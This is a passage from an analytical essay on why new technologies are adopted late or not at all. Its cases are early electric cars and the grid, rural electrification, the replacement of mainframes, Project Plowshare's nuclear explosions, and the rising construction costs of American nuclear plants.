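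Taalbi and Nielsen then asked what manufacturers would have chosen if the grid had spread sooner. They ran their model as if the country had already reached its 1917 or 1922 level of electrification in 1902. In both cases the balance tipped towards electric cars, especially in metropolitan areas. With the 1922 level, electric cars might have taken 68 to 79% of the market, according to Bakker's commentary on the study, *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (2021). Taalbi and Nielsen think the most plausible outcome would have been a divided market, with electric cars in cities and gasoline cars for touring and the countryside. Taalbi also acknowledged in ECD Online's *Why were early electric cars market failures?* that other obstacles remained, such as low speed.

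A simulation of this kind can show how much the measured relationship between electricity and car making would matter if it were causal, but not whether it is. Counties that got electricity early were probably also richer and more urban, and a firm making expensive town cars had good reasons to set up there anyway. The study allowed for roads and local market conditions, but it may have missed other differences.

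The exercise also assumes a very large change. Building the 1922 grid by 1902 would have required cheap power from large stations, and Devine dates the predominance of the steam turbine, which made such stations economical, to around 1917. An earlier grid would have changed other things too, including the factories that made gasoline cars. The exercise therefore can't support a range as precise as 68 to 79%. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that electric cars were competitive where there was power and a paved road, so an inferior car is not enough to explain why they were rare elsewhere.

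### Farms without power lines

American farms are a better test, because someone eventually supplied the missing complements. By 1915 engineers could transmit power as far as 100 miles, and most farmers lived within that distance of a generating station. Yet in 1935, 53 years after the first central station opened, only 10.9% of farms had electricity, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, the Rural Electrification Administration's history of its own work.

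Utilities did not expect rural lines to be profitable, since each mile served only a few customers. Those willing to build usually charged the farmer $2,000 to $3,000 a mile for construction, and then more for power than customers in town paid. They had some evidence that farms could benefit from electricity. In the 1920s a committee funded largely by the power industry built a six-mile line to 20 farms near Red Wing, Minnesota, and equipped ten of the farmhouses with almost every electrical appliance then made. Those farmers found that their operating costs fell as their electricity bills rose. The trial did not settle how other farmers would pay for the line and the appliances.

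President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935 with $100 million to lend or grant. A committee of private utilities told the agency's head, the engineer Morris Cooke, that very few farms that needed electricity for their main work still lacked it. The industry also thought farmers were too poor to pay for service. Cooke called that nonsense in his first radio message, citing a survey of the Mississippi Valley in which seven farms had a car and four had a telephone for every one that had electricity. In a study published in 1933, he had calculated that companies could build rural lines for $300 to $1,500 a mile less than they claimed.

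A 1936 act allowed the agency to lend for up to 25 years at about the government's own borrowing rate, for lines and for home wiring and appliances. A farmer a mile from the nearest line no longer had to find $2,000 at once. At 3% interest, repaying that sum over 25 years costs about $115 a year. The agency was likely to approve a loan if organisers could sign up three members per mile. Three farms sharing the payment would each owe about $38 a year, plus the cost of power. Most of the change came from spreading F over more years and more households.

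Somebody still had to borrow the money and run the lines. Few power companies applied, and Cooke thought the rates they proposed were too high, so most of the work fell to cooperatives, which their customers own. Farmers knew cooperatives well, but only 33 electric ones existed in 1930, according to the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. Most states had no law prohibiting or providing for them. The agency's lawyers drafted a model law in 1937, and 23 states had cleared the way for electric cooperatives by 1940. Local organisers went from farm to farm collecting $5 membership fees, sometimes accepting $2 and a promise of the rest.

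Kitchens and Fishback (2015), in *Flip the Switch*, report that the loans doubled the number of farm homes with electricity within five years. By 1960 nearly every farm household had it. *Rural Lines* is a celebratory account, and cheap government credit was a subsidy as well as a complement, much like the state money behind railway electrification in India. But the farms were probably worth connecting, since *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* estimates that the benefits of extending the American grid exceeded the costs even in thinly populated areas. By 1930 the technology had been ready for fifteen years, and the main things missing were credit, organisation and law.

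### The computer users who moved last

In each of these cases, someone outside the business could supply much of what was missing. Co-invention is harder to buy, because users must work out for themselves how to reorganise their work. The best study of its effect, Bresnahan and Greenstein's *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), examines how large organisations replaced mainframes, the central computers that ran payrolls, reservations and bank accounts. From the late 1980s, networks of personal computers and smaller machines called servers could do much of the same work and were easier to use. Many technologists expected organisations to switch quickly.

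Bresnahan and Greenstein expected the organisations with the most complicated systems to be the last to switch from mainframes. Their systems were tied into many people's jobs and into dealings with customers, so changing the computers meant redesigning all of that as well. A competing theory, popular in the trade press, predicted that these organisations would switch first because they were the unhappiest with their mainframes.

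Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 American computing centres, close to 60% of those using large systems, from 1989 to 1994. They measured complexity by the software that each centre reported in 1989, just before networks began to spread, and recorded when it first bought a server and when it removed its last mainframe. Centres that did a lot of scientific calculation bought servers first. Their calculations could be difficult, but few other people's jobs depended on how the centres ran them. Centres that had built their own complicated databases and communications systems took over 25% longer to start buying servers. Oil, chemical and electrical companies moved earlier than banks, insurers and state governments. By the end of 1994 about 60% of the centres had bought servers, but only 15% had removed their last mainframe.

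The same data count against two other explanations. Many people blamed IBM and other mainframe makers for locking customers in, but centres that relied on those makers' software generally finished no later, though they did start later. Programs from smaller software firms held centres back longer, often because those firms had too few customers to justify rewriting them for the new machines. Others blamed computer departments for protecting their own jobs. Complicated centres with a lot of in-house software were slow to start, as this theory predicts, but were no slower to remove the last mainframe.

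Bresnahan and Greenstein did not measure how much each centre stood to gain from switching. The centres with the most complicated systems may have switched last because mainframes were better for complicated work, and the researchers say that the new systems were not better in every respect. But if those centres had preferred mainframes, one would expect them to have been more likely than others to add mainframe capacity, and they were not. It is less clear whether switching became easier. The researchers' statistical model suggests that quick switches became more common relative to slow ones, but their raw counts point the other way. The share of switches in which a centre kept its full mainframe capacity for a year after adding servers rose from under a quarter to about half.

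### Delay or absence?

Factories, farms and most large computing centres adopted the technology in the end. Missing complements mostly explain why adoption took so long, and when a domain is skipped for good, there is usually some other cause. If a use is valuable, somebody has a reason to build whatever it needs, so the obstacle should eventually disappear.

However, a temporary lack of complements can become permanent if the rival method improves in the meantime. For example, if charging stations for a town would cost $100,000 a year and an electric car would save its driver $50 a year compared with a gasoline car, the stations are worth building once 2,000 people drive electric cars. But nobody wants to buy an electric car before there are stations, or build stations before there are electric cars. If gasoline cars then improve until the saving is only $10, the stations need 10,000 drivers,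 and if the saving disappears, no number of drivers is enough. Gasoline cars had several decades to improve while the grid was still reaching American households. By the time it had reached them, electric cars faced a good, cheap rival with fuel on sale almost everywhere, and the first explanation applied.

Some complements also never become worth building. Overhead wires are a complement to electric locomotives, but most American freight lines never had enough traffic to pay for them.

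The adoption figures for 1930 would have put farms among the domains electricity had skipped, but thirty years later nearly all farms had it. A more useful question would have been whether the missing complements were expensive or just unorganised, which Cooke tried to find out in his cost study.

### Making the explanation testable

A more serious objection is that missing complements can explain any failure after the fact. Nuclear cargo ships lacked ports that would readily admit them, a pool of trained engineers and cheap insurance. A supporter could call all of these missing complements and say the ships were merely early. If every obstacle counts as a complement, the explanation can't be wrong, and we can't use it to predict which domains will open.

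To avoid this, its supporters have to name the complement and estimate its cost before the outcome is known, and show that the technology already pays where the complement exists. Electric cars more or less pass this test, since they sold in cities with power and paved roads. Resistance heating in furnaces fails it, because factories already have electricity and the heaters are cheap, so there is little left to build, but gas still costs less.

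The explanation should also predict the order in which users adopt. New factories should install unit drive before old ones, and centres with simple software should leave their mainframes before those with complicated software. Bresnahan and Greenstein's study is persuasive largely because they measured complexity before most centres switched and tested the explanation against a theory that predicted the reverse order. An explanation based only on the size of the gain would often predict the wrong order.

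The best test is to supply the complement in some places and not in others. Van Dijk, Delacrétaz and Lanz (2022), in *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision*, came close to this with data on electric cars in 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017. They compared municipalities that got charging stations with a weighted mix of municipalities that never did. One year after the stations arrived, electric car registrations were 5.4% higher than in the comparison group for municipalities with one station, and 8% higher for those with several. After two years the differences were 21.7% and 46.2%. Companies and officials may have put stations where they expected demand to grow, which would exaggerate the effect. Norway had also exempted electric cars from heavy purchase taxes, so the cars were already good value, and stations would probably have increased registrations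 much less for a car that people didn't want.

A prediction also needs a time limit, or its supporters can always say that the complement is still incomplete. The reasonable limit depends on what is missing. Farm connections doubled within five years of the first loans, because a cooperative could build a line fairly quickly once it had the money and the legal right. Factories took several decades, because owners waited for buildings and machines to wear out. If the complements have been in place for the full time limit and few people have adopted the technology, the gain was probably too small.

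## Third explanation: danger, regulation and public refusal

In most of the cases so far, potential buyers were free to adopt the technology but either preferred something cheaper or could not yet use it profitably. Sometimes the decision belongs to others, such as regulators, voters, ethics committees or people who live near the site. The best evidence that refusal creates skipped domains would be a refused use that was technically possible, promised large value and had willing buyers. Project Plowshare, the American attempt to use nuclear explosions for digging and gas extraction, at first seems to meet these conditions.

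### Digging with nuclear explosives

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear technology, set up Plowshare in 1957. Hydrogen bombs had recently made very large explosions cheap, and they left less fallout than earlier bombs of the same energy. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California calculated that 520 explosions could cut a 160-mile canal through the Negev desert as an alternative to the Suez Canal, according to Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024). Livermore's plans for 1959 and 1960, listed in the US Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, included harbours in Alaska, artificial aquifers and extracting oil from tar sands.

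Between December 1961 and May 1973 the AEC set off 35 nuclear explosives in 27 tests, proving that they could move earth. The Sedan test in Nevada in 1962, equivalent to 104,000 tons of TNT, threw out 6.5 million cubic yards of sand and gravel and left a crater 1,280 feet across. It also spread detectable fallout as far as Illinois, and health officials in Utah found radioactive iodine in milk.

By then the AEC had spent four years planning a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska, about 48 kilometres from an Inupiat community at Point Hope. The harbour would have been frozen for nine months a year, and the coal it was supposed to serve was far away, along a route only dog teams could travel. Biologists working under contract to the AEC found that lichen trapped fallout from distant weapons tests, that caribou ate the lichen, and that the people who ate the caribou already had alarming levels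 of radioactivity in their bodies. Residents, biologists and conservationists organised against the project, and in 1962 the AEC suspended it indefinitely.

The most ambitious proposal was a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. For this project, the AEC also had to satisfy the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. The AEC believed it could keep fallout low enough to comply. But *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) reports that debris from a test in Nevada nearly drifted into Canada, and that up to 30,000 people might have had to leave their homes for the canal. In 1970 a government commission advised against making any canal decision that relied on nuclear excavation. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*, the commission also concluded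 that traffic would not exceed the existing canal's capacity until 1995, so there was little reason to dig a new one by any method.

### Gas that nobody sold

Natural gas looked more promising because companies were willing to pay for the tests. Some gas lies in rock so dense that it hardly flows to a well. A deep nuclear explosion creates a cavity, the roof falls in to form a tall chimney of broken rock, and fractures around the chimney let the gas escape. In the Gasbuggy test of December 1967, the AEC and the El Paso Natural Gas Company tried this in New Mexico with a 29-kiloton explosive. Gas production rose to between six and eight times its previous rate.

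The explosion also left tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the gas. Engineers could not filter it out, and El Paso never sold any of the gas. In Colorado, the Rulison test of 1969 cost nearly $11 million and released gas worth at most $1.5 million. In the Rio Blanco test of 1973, three explosives in one well made separate cavities instead of a single connected one, and the gas contained strontium-90, a more dangerous contaminant. Private companies covered 85% of Rio Blanco's $8.9 million cost and got nothing back.

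The hazard to customers was probably small. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, reports that engineers had reduced the projected public dose from commercial use of gas from nuclear wells to less than 1% of background radiation. Nordyke, who had worked at Livermore, concludes that Americans in the early 1970s would hardly accept any product containing radioactivity, however little. That attitude was not unreasonable, because the gas heated a house no better than other gas, and unless it was much cheaper, customers would be taking a small risk without any benefit.

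### What ended Plowshare

Public opposition, treaty limits, contamination and poor economics all contributed, but they affected different projects. The treaty was a serious obstacle to the canal but largely irrelevant to the gas wells, where the explosions stayed deep underground. Contamination kept the gas off the market, though poor economics would probably have stopped the gas programme anyway. By 1974 the government and companies had invested about $82 million in the three gas tests, and 25 years of production would have recovered only 15 to 40% of that investment, according to the Department of Energy's history. Hydrofracturing, which breaks rock with high-pressure fluid, was also becoming available and did not make the gas radioactive.

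The figure of 15 to 40% appears to charge the whole development programme to three wells, so it is less damning than it looks. Nordyke says that the method needed hundreds of wells over several decades to pay. If all $82 million had been a one-off cost, spreading it over 300 wells would have reduced it to about $270,000 per well. In the adoption condition, public opposition held down q, the number of wells, and so kept F/q high. A protester at Rulison recalled in Colorado Public Radio's *Want To Trigger A Nuke In Colorado?* (2019) that officials had spoken openly of 100 to 200 further explosions along a 20-mile stretch of the state. In 1974, 58% of Colorado's voters approved a constitutional amendment that prohibits nuclear detonations without a statewide vote. The last test had taken place more than a year earlier, so the amendment did more to prevent a revival than to end the programme.

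Public opposition clearly stopped Ketch, Columbia Gas's plan to create underground gas storage in Pennsylvania with a 24-kiloton explosion. A local newspaper pointed out that the project, if successful, would employ two to four men, and opponents collected 4,600 signatures. Columbia Gas withdrew in 1968, within three months of a public forum at which the audience questioned its panel for over three and a half hours. When it withdrew, nobody had found out what the storage would cost or whether it would leak.

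The Soviet Union offers a rough comparison, since its citizens had little power to object. It carried out 122 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988. Over half were for two uses that became routine, storing gas condensate in salt cavities and mapping the Earth's crust with shock waves. So American refusal may have prevented something like the storage business that Ketch was meant to start. But Soviet planners also tested gas extraction and the digging of canals and reservoirs, and neither became routine. Soviet use is also weak evidence that the explosions were profitable, because the state did not have to earn a commercial return. The programme ended in 1989 under an arms-control moratorium on all Soviet nuclear tests.

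Public refusal therefore explains less of Plowshare's failure than the project's reputation suggests. It stopped Ketch and helped to stop the Alaskan harbour, but the harbour had little value, and a better method was being developed for the gas wells.

### Putting a price on restraint

Jeffrey Heninger's case studies for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) involve much larger sums. For each technology, he estimated the value at stake and examined who stood to gain and who had blocked it.

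| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | $16 billion and up to 20,000 lives a year | New reactors replace coal and cost far less than recent American ones |
| Geoengineering (reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | The particles work, with modest side effects |
| Challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives or more | Vaccines arrive two to six months earlier |

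Heninger's nuclear estimate assumes that reactors under different regulation could produce a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, for $20 a megawatt-hour less than coal. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be marginal and the lives saved would fall to about 2,000 a year. The assumed price also depends on how much of the rise in reactor costs came from regulation, which is disputed.

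The estimate for challenge trials is the least secure. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers wait for some volunteers to catch the disease, but in a challenge trial they infect volunteers on purpose, and the trial takes about two months. Heninger assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but he also reports that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months, and at least eight months even at its fastest. Even if they had started in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, the month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Saving much time would have required preparing faster than anyone had before, or exposing volunteers directly to infected people, a riskier plan that Heninger calls very speculative.

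The number of lives saved is also uncertain. In his main estimate, Heninger spreads the pandemic's American deaths evenly over 25 months and assumes earlier vaccines would have removed two of those months, saving 90,000 to 110,000 people. When he instead compares deaths before and after vaccination, he gets 20,000, which he considers too low. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes a study that was more favourable on timing, estimating a gain of one to eight months and between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

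### How refusal lasts

If the value was anywhere near this large, something must have held back the people who wanted it. Rick Korzekwa, who summarised the project for AI Impacts, draws several mechanisms from the three cases. One is that regulators are cautious because they are blamed more for harm they allow than for benefits they prevent. The same imbalance affects the ethics boards that review medical research. Researchers generally cannot appeal a refusal, and nobody can name the patients whom a faster trial would have saved. Pfizer and Moderna had strong reasons to hurry, but the people who could refuse permission did not share in the profits.

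Strong norms make much of the enforcement unnecessary. Korzekwa expects that if Pfizer had broken the rules and infected volunteers, it would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps gone out of business. He says an oil company that paid to cool the planet would look like a villain in a Bond film. Executives therefore never seriously consider such plans, let alone weigh the fine against the profit.

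Opponents also cite memorable accidents and scandals for decades afterward. Critics of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Korzekwa is unsure whether such events change people's minds or just give existing opponents a good example. Italy's experience suggests they change minds. In 2008, Italians elected a government that planned new reactors, but in a 2011 referendum, a few months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

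Blocking a technology also stops people from learning how to make it cheaper and safer, which becomes a reason to keep blocking it. Geoengineering is the clearest case. According to Heninger, large countries won't consider deploying it without outdoor experiments that measure its effects and risks. Researchers proposed two such experiments after 2010, and campaigners helped stop both, arguing in part that nobody had shown the method to be safe. A similar cycle may have kept nuclear reactors expensive, though the causes are harder to separate in that case.

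Norms can also weaken quickly. Before 2006 scientists published one or two papers a year on geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, because most of their colleagues considered the subject improper. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published on it, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that over 250 people attended a three-day meeting on the subject in Reykjavik in October 2026. Meanwhile a different group of opponents has appeared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* counts 70 bills to ban such work in 29 American states in the latest legislative session, and attributes many of them to the belief that aircraft are secretly spraying chemicals. Only one of the bills passed, but Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have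 bans.

### Why France built reactors and Italy closed them

France and Italy made different choices about nuclear power despite being neighbours with similar incomes and access to the same designs, so cost alone does not explain where it spread. Both lacked oil, and both had reactors running by the 1960s. After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government announced a huge building programme without public or parliamentary debate. Protesters had much less success there than elsewhere, and between 1975 and 1990 France connected 52 reactors to its grid, according to AEI's *How Europe Undermined Its Own Energy Security*. Reactors now supply about 70% of its electricity.

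Italy had four nuclear power stations when the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986. In a referendum the next year, 70 to 80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three technical questions about nuclear power. Italy had closed all four stations by 1990. The pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 put the cost of that decision at over €50 billion, though it was arguing for new reactors and had an interest in a high estimate.

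Germany's exit is better evidence than Italy's because economic explanations fit it poorly. Builders had started no new German reactors after 1982, perhaps partly because of cost. But in 2011, after Fukushima, Chancellor Merkel's government immediately shut eight working reactors and set a deadline for the rest, and the last one closed in April 2023. The owners had paid for these plants long before, so most of F in the adoption condition was already spent and could not be recovered. A plant was therefore worth keeping open as long as its electricity sold for more than the plant cost to run. Heninger cites an American estimate of $29 a megawatt-hour for keeping an existing reactor running, well below the cost of electricity from a new coal plant.

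A political decision to refuse a technology can also be reversed. Italy's government has turned back towards nuclear power, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has heavily criticised the closure of his country's last reactors in 2023. But closed reactors are hard to restart, so a brief period of refusal can have effects for decades afterwards.

### Who would have collected the money?

Korzekwa's main doubt, whether anyone could have captured the value, is well founded for geoengineering. Heninger estimates the net benefit to a large country at around $10 billion a year, at most 1% of his estimate of the benefit to the world. A government may be acting in its own interest when it declines to spend billions on a controversial scheme and take the blame for any droughts that follow.

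Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have earned billions in extra profit by launching its vaccine two months earlier. Korzekwa doubts it, because demand was not changing quickly and the companies might have sold about as many doses later. For new American reactors, many of the gains would have been cleaner air, which utilities cannot charge for.

The doubt is much weaker for Germany's reactors, which were already selling electricity, and for Plowshare, where gas companies paid most of the cost of two tests. Refusal is most convincing as an explanation when someone had already invested in the use and then lost the money because of a decision by others.

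### When refusal was reasonable

Even where refusal was decisive, it may have been right. Residents of Point Hope would have received the fallout and almost none of the benefit. The AEC had also been overconfident about containment. At Gnome, its first Plowshare test, in New Mexico in 1961, radioactive steam escaped from the shaft in front of invited reporters and foreign officials. And permitting peaceful explosions would have made nuclear tests harder to ban, because an explosive for digging canals closely resembles a weapon.

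The 1974 law that created the present system of ethics boards was a response to abuses in medical research. At the Willowbrook School in New York, for example, doctors deliberately gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children from the 1950s to the early 1970s. Ethics boards have since approved dozens of challenge trials, for malaria, cholera and other diseases, so the system restricts the method without prohibiting it. During the pandemic, one critic also argued in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2020) that with close to 100,000 new confirmed cases a day, an ordinary trial would find enough infections without anyone infecting volunteers. The vaccine trials that finished that November supported this argument.

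Germany's nuclear exit is harder to defend on grounds of safety. Heninger cites a study of the closure of half the country's reactors, which estimated that it added $1.6 billion a year in generating costs, $1.8 billion a year in carbon costs and 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. It avoided about $0.2 billion a year in waste costs and accident risk. That benefit would have to be 17 times larger to cover the generating and carbon costs, even without counting the deaths. Nobody can calculate the chance of a very large accident precisely, and some voters may object to leaving radioactive waste to later generations whatever the expected cost. But danger, as measured in deaths, is a poor guide to which technologies people refuse. By the figures Heninger uses, coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power 0.03, and most of the nuclear deaths in that count came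 from the evacuation around Fukushima.

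## Was nuclear power stopped by regulation or by construction cost?

Germany closed working reactors by political decision. The American federal government never did that, but utilities stopped ordering new reactors. Supporters of nuclear power tend to blame safety rules, while critics tend to blame construction costs. The records are unusually good for settling this argument, because American utilities finished more than a hundred reactors and other countries built similar ones under different rules.

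### From Oyster Creek to Vogtle

According to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), the industry and the government agreed in the early 1960s that nuclear power would not compete with coal until the 1970s. Then, in December 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey at a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt. Coal plants cost $110 to $160 per kilowatt and needed more expensive fuel. Reactor makers sold 13 plants on fixed-price terms before General Electric withdrew the offer in June 1966, and utilities ordered 52 reactors in 1966 and 1967. The makers had to absorb any overruns on the fixed-price plants, so the recorded prices are well below what those plants cost to build.

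The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, published in 1986, compared utilities' cost forecasts with actual costs for 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. It measured overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt.

| Construction began | Estimate at the start | Estimate at the halfway point | Final cost |
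|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $414 | $623 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $552 | $1,062 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $683 | $1,407 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $824 | $1,891 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $1,132 | $2,346 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $1,065 | $2,132 |

Utilities that started plants in 1974–75 expected to pay $615, almost exactly what the plants of 1966–67 ended up costing. They paid nearly four times as much.

Other data show a steeper rise. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports that plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. The government's averages are lower partly because they leave out reactors due to open after 1986, which were probably among the most expensive.

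Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only reactors that American builders have both started and finished this century. The first estimate was $14 billion. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) puts the final bill at about $35 billion and the overnight cost at about $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 dollars. That is $7,730 in 2010 dollars, roughly eight times the cost per kilowatt of the plants begun in the late 1960s. The owners of VC Summer, a similar project in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

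Utilities lost interest in reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted. In 1975 and 1976 they placed seven orders and cancelled sixteen, and they placed their last orders of the century in 1978. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report to Congress, gives two main reasons. Growth in electricity demand fell from 7.1% a year before 1973 to 2.6% afterwards, so utilities needed fewer plants of any kind. They cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units, mainly because the real cost of a reactor had risen more than fivefold, compared with about threefold for a coal plant.

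So construction cost, together with weak demand, ended the orders. It is harder to determine how much of the cost increase regulation caused.

### Taking the rise apart

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports the overnight costs of 107 American plants. Forecasters usually assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total capacity built doubles. One industry guideline assumes a rate of 6% once builders have completed 8,000 megawatts of a design. The measured rate was −115%, meaning that each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. After three doublings, the guideline would predict a 17% saving, but at the measured rate the cost would be about ten times as high.

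An average for the whole industry could hide designs that became cheaper, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs that had passed 8,000 megawatts. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. This is strong evidence that repeating a design did not bring American costs down, though plants of the same nominal design differed in many details. Some early plants may also look cheap because the makers sold them at a loss. A learning rate also cannot separate the effect of experience from the effects of anything else that grew over the same years, including the number of safety rules.

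To find out why costs rose, Eash-Gates and colleagues split the estimated cost of a widely used Westinghouse reactor in 1976 and 1987 into 61 items. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase between those years. They cover support for construction, such as engineers' offices, site supervisors and temporary buildings, rather than the concrete, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself.

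People who blame regulation often cite this figure, but it is weak evidence. A utility may need more supervisors because inspectors demand more paperwork or because its own site is badly organised. In 1988 the cost database listed causes of both kinds, including the growing number of safety rules, designs that engineers finished too late for the builders, and low morale among workers.

The researchers therefore studied one part more closely, the containment building, an airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. In simplified form, the direct cost of each material in it is

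V × (p + w/v)

where V is the volume needed per unit of the plant's capacity, p is the material's price, w is the hourly wage and v is the volume that a worker installs in an hour. If v halves, the labour cost doubles, even if the drawings and wages stay the same.

Between 1976 and 1987, the design of the containment building stayed the same, but the rate at which workers installed its materials fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. About 80% of the building's total cost increase came between 1987 and 2017, a period in which Westinghouse introduced the AP1000, the design used at Vogtle. The AP1000 relies on natural airflow to cool the reactor in an emergency, which requires a gap between the steel shell and the concrete. Each layer therefore has to support itself, and the steel is five times as thick as in the earlier design.

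The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues used engineering judgement, checked against patents and journal papers, to divide the increase among causes. They attributed roughly 30% to safety staff and inspections slowing work on site, and another 30% to research and development, including the new design. Most of the remaining 40% or so came from performance on site worsening for other reasons, such as workers waiting for tools.

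The 30% for safety interference is probably a low estimate of what regulation added, because safety goals also influenced the redesign and may have contributed to some of the problems on site. The figure also applies to a single building, whose direct cost was only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress cites the figure as showing that regulation caused at least 30% of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988, which the study doesn't support.

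The productivity figures are less open to dispute. Output per worker fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction as in American construction generally. At Vogtle and VC Summer, workers installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly.

### The case for regulation

American safety rules multiplied in the years when costs rose fastest. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff, quoted by the Institute for Progress, counted 21 official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Citing an industry group, he reported that the changes of the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design work. According to a 1980 estimate, rules introduced between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised plant costs by 176%.

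Many of the new rules also applied to plants that were already half built. Designers can easily leave room for a pipe before a beam is installed. Afterwards, workers have to cut the beam, strengthen it or move the pipe, and other crews may have to wait. Because utilities could not predict the final design, they often hired contractors on terms that reimbursed whatever the work cost, which gave the contractors little reason to economise.

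Documentation made small problems expensive as well. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, when two parts interfered with each other, an engineer had to evaluate the conflict and approve a new drawing before the crew could continue. This took days or weeks and happened thousands of times. For every safety-related circuit, the builders recorded the reel the wire came from and the names of the crew who installed it. By one estimate, quality control accounts for 23% of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its structural steel.

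The timing of the cost increases also fits the regulatory explanation. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, finds two distinct jumps in cost. The first followed the 1971 Calvert Cliffs court ruling, which required much fuller environmental reviews. Licensing stopped for about two years, and reactors completed under the new rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. The second followed Three Mile Island. Reactors under construction at the time had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished earlier.

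That last comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the accident. Builders had started many of the unfinished plants later, when costs were already higher, and plants running badly behind schedule were more likely to be unfinished in 1979. Still, Montgomery and Quirk reached a similar conclusion about the 1970s a year before the accident. They attributed most of the cost increases up to 1970 to shortages of equipment and construction capacity, and most of the later increases to changes in licensing.

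Local politics may also have mattered. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that pro-environmental attitudes and policies were associated with higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This is consistent with opponents raising costs, but the author calls the evidence only suggestive and asks for a larger sample of non-nuclear plants.

### Same rules, different costs

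Plants built under the same rules at the same time differed substantially in cost, which suggests that regulation does not explain most of it. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction built reactors for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager. Their costs also fell with experience, while the other utilities' costs did not. The utilities that managed their own construction may have been more capable to begin with, but that would also be a difference in management.

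Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared two standard cost models for reactors entering service in 1987. A plant with median experience cost $2.53 billion before interest and took 98 months to build, while a plant typical of the few cheapest cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months. With interest included, the researchers attributed 41% of the cost difference to design and management, 26% to construction subcontractors, 22% to the regulator and 11% to equipment suppliers.

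The regulator's 22% depends on assuming that rule changes caused all the rework due to unfinished designs. If utilities sometimes started building too early for their own reasons, the true share is lower. But the comparison leaves out whatever the rules added to both plants, which could be a lot, so it is better evidence that management mattered than that regulation was unimportant.

Costs also rose before the rules multiplied. *Nuclear Plant Costs* (Davis 2016) cites a government report that found costs rose 15 to 20% in the year to March 1968, when there was little organised opposition and no requirement for environmental impact statements. Wages and materials accounted for about six percentage points, and higher interest rates and longer schedules added more. But the report also listed changing safety requirements as a cause, so even this early increase was partly regulatory. Davis cites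 another study, from the early 1970s, in which only about 12% of the change notices issued during construction came from regulatory requirements. That figure doesn't measure how much each change cost, and the study predates most of the new regulatory guides.

In a 1980 study, craft workers at nuclear sites reported losing 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and poor coordination, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Changes in regulation are an obvious cause of the rework and could also have disrupted deliveries. But a site where workers lose more than a quarter of a forty-hour week to missing materials and tools also has an ordinary management problem.

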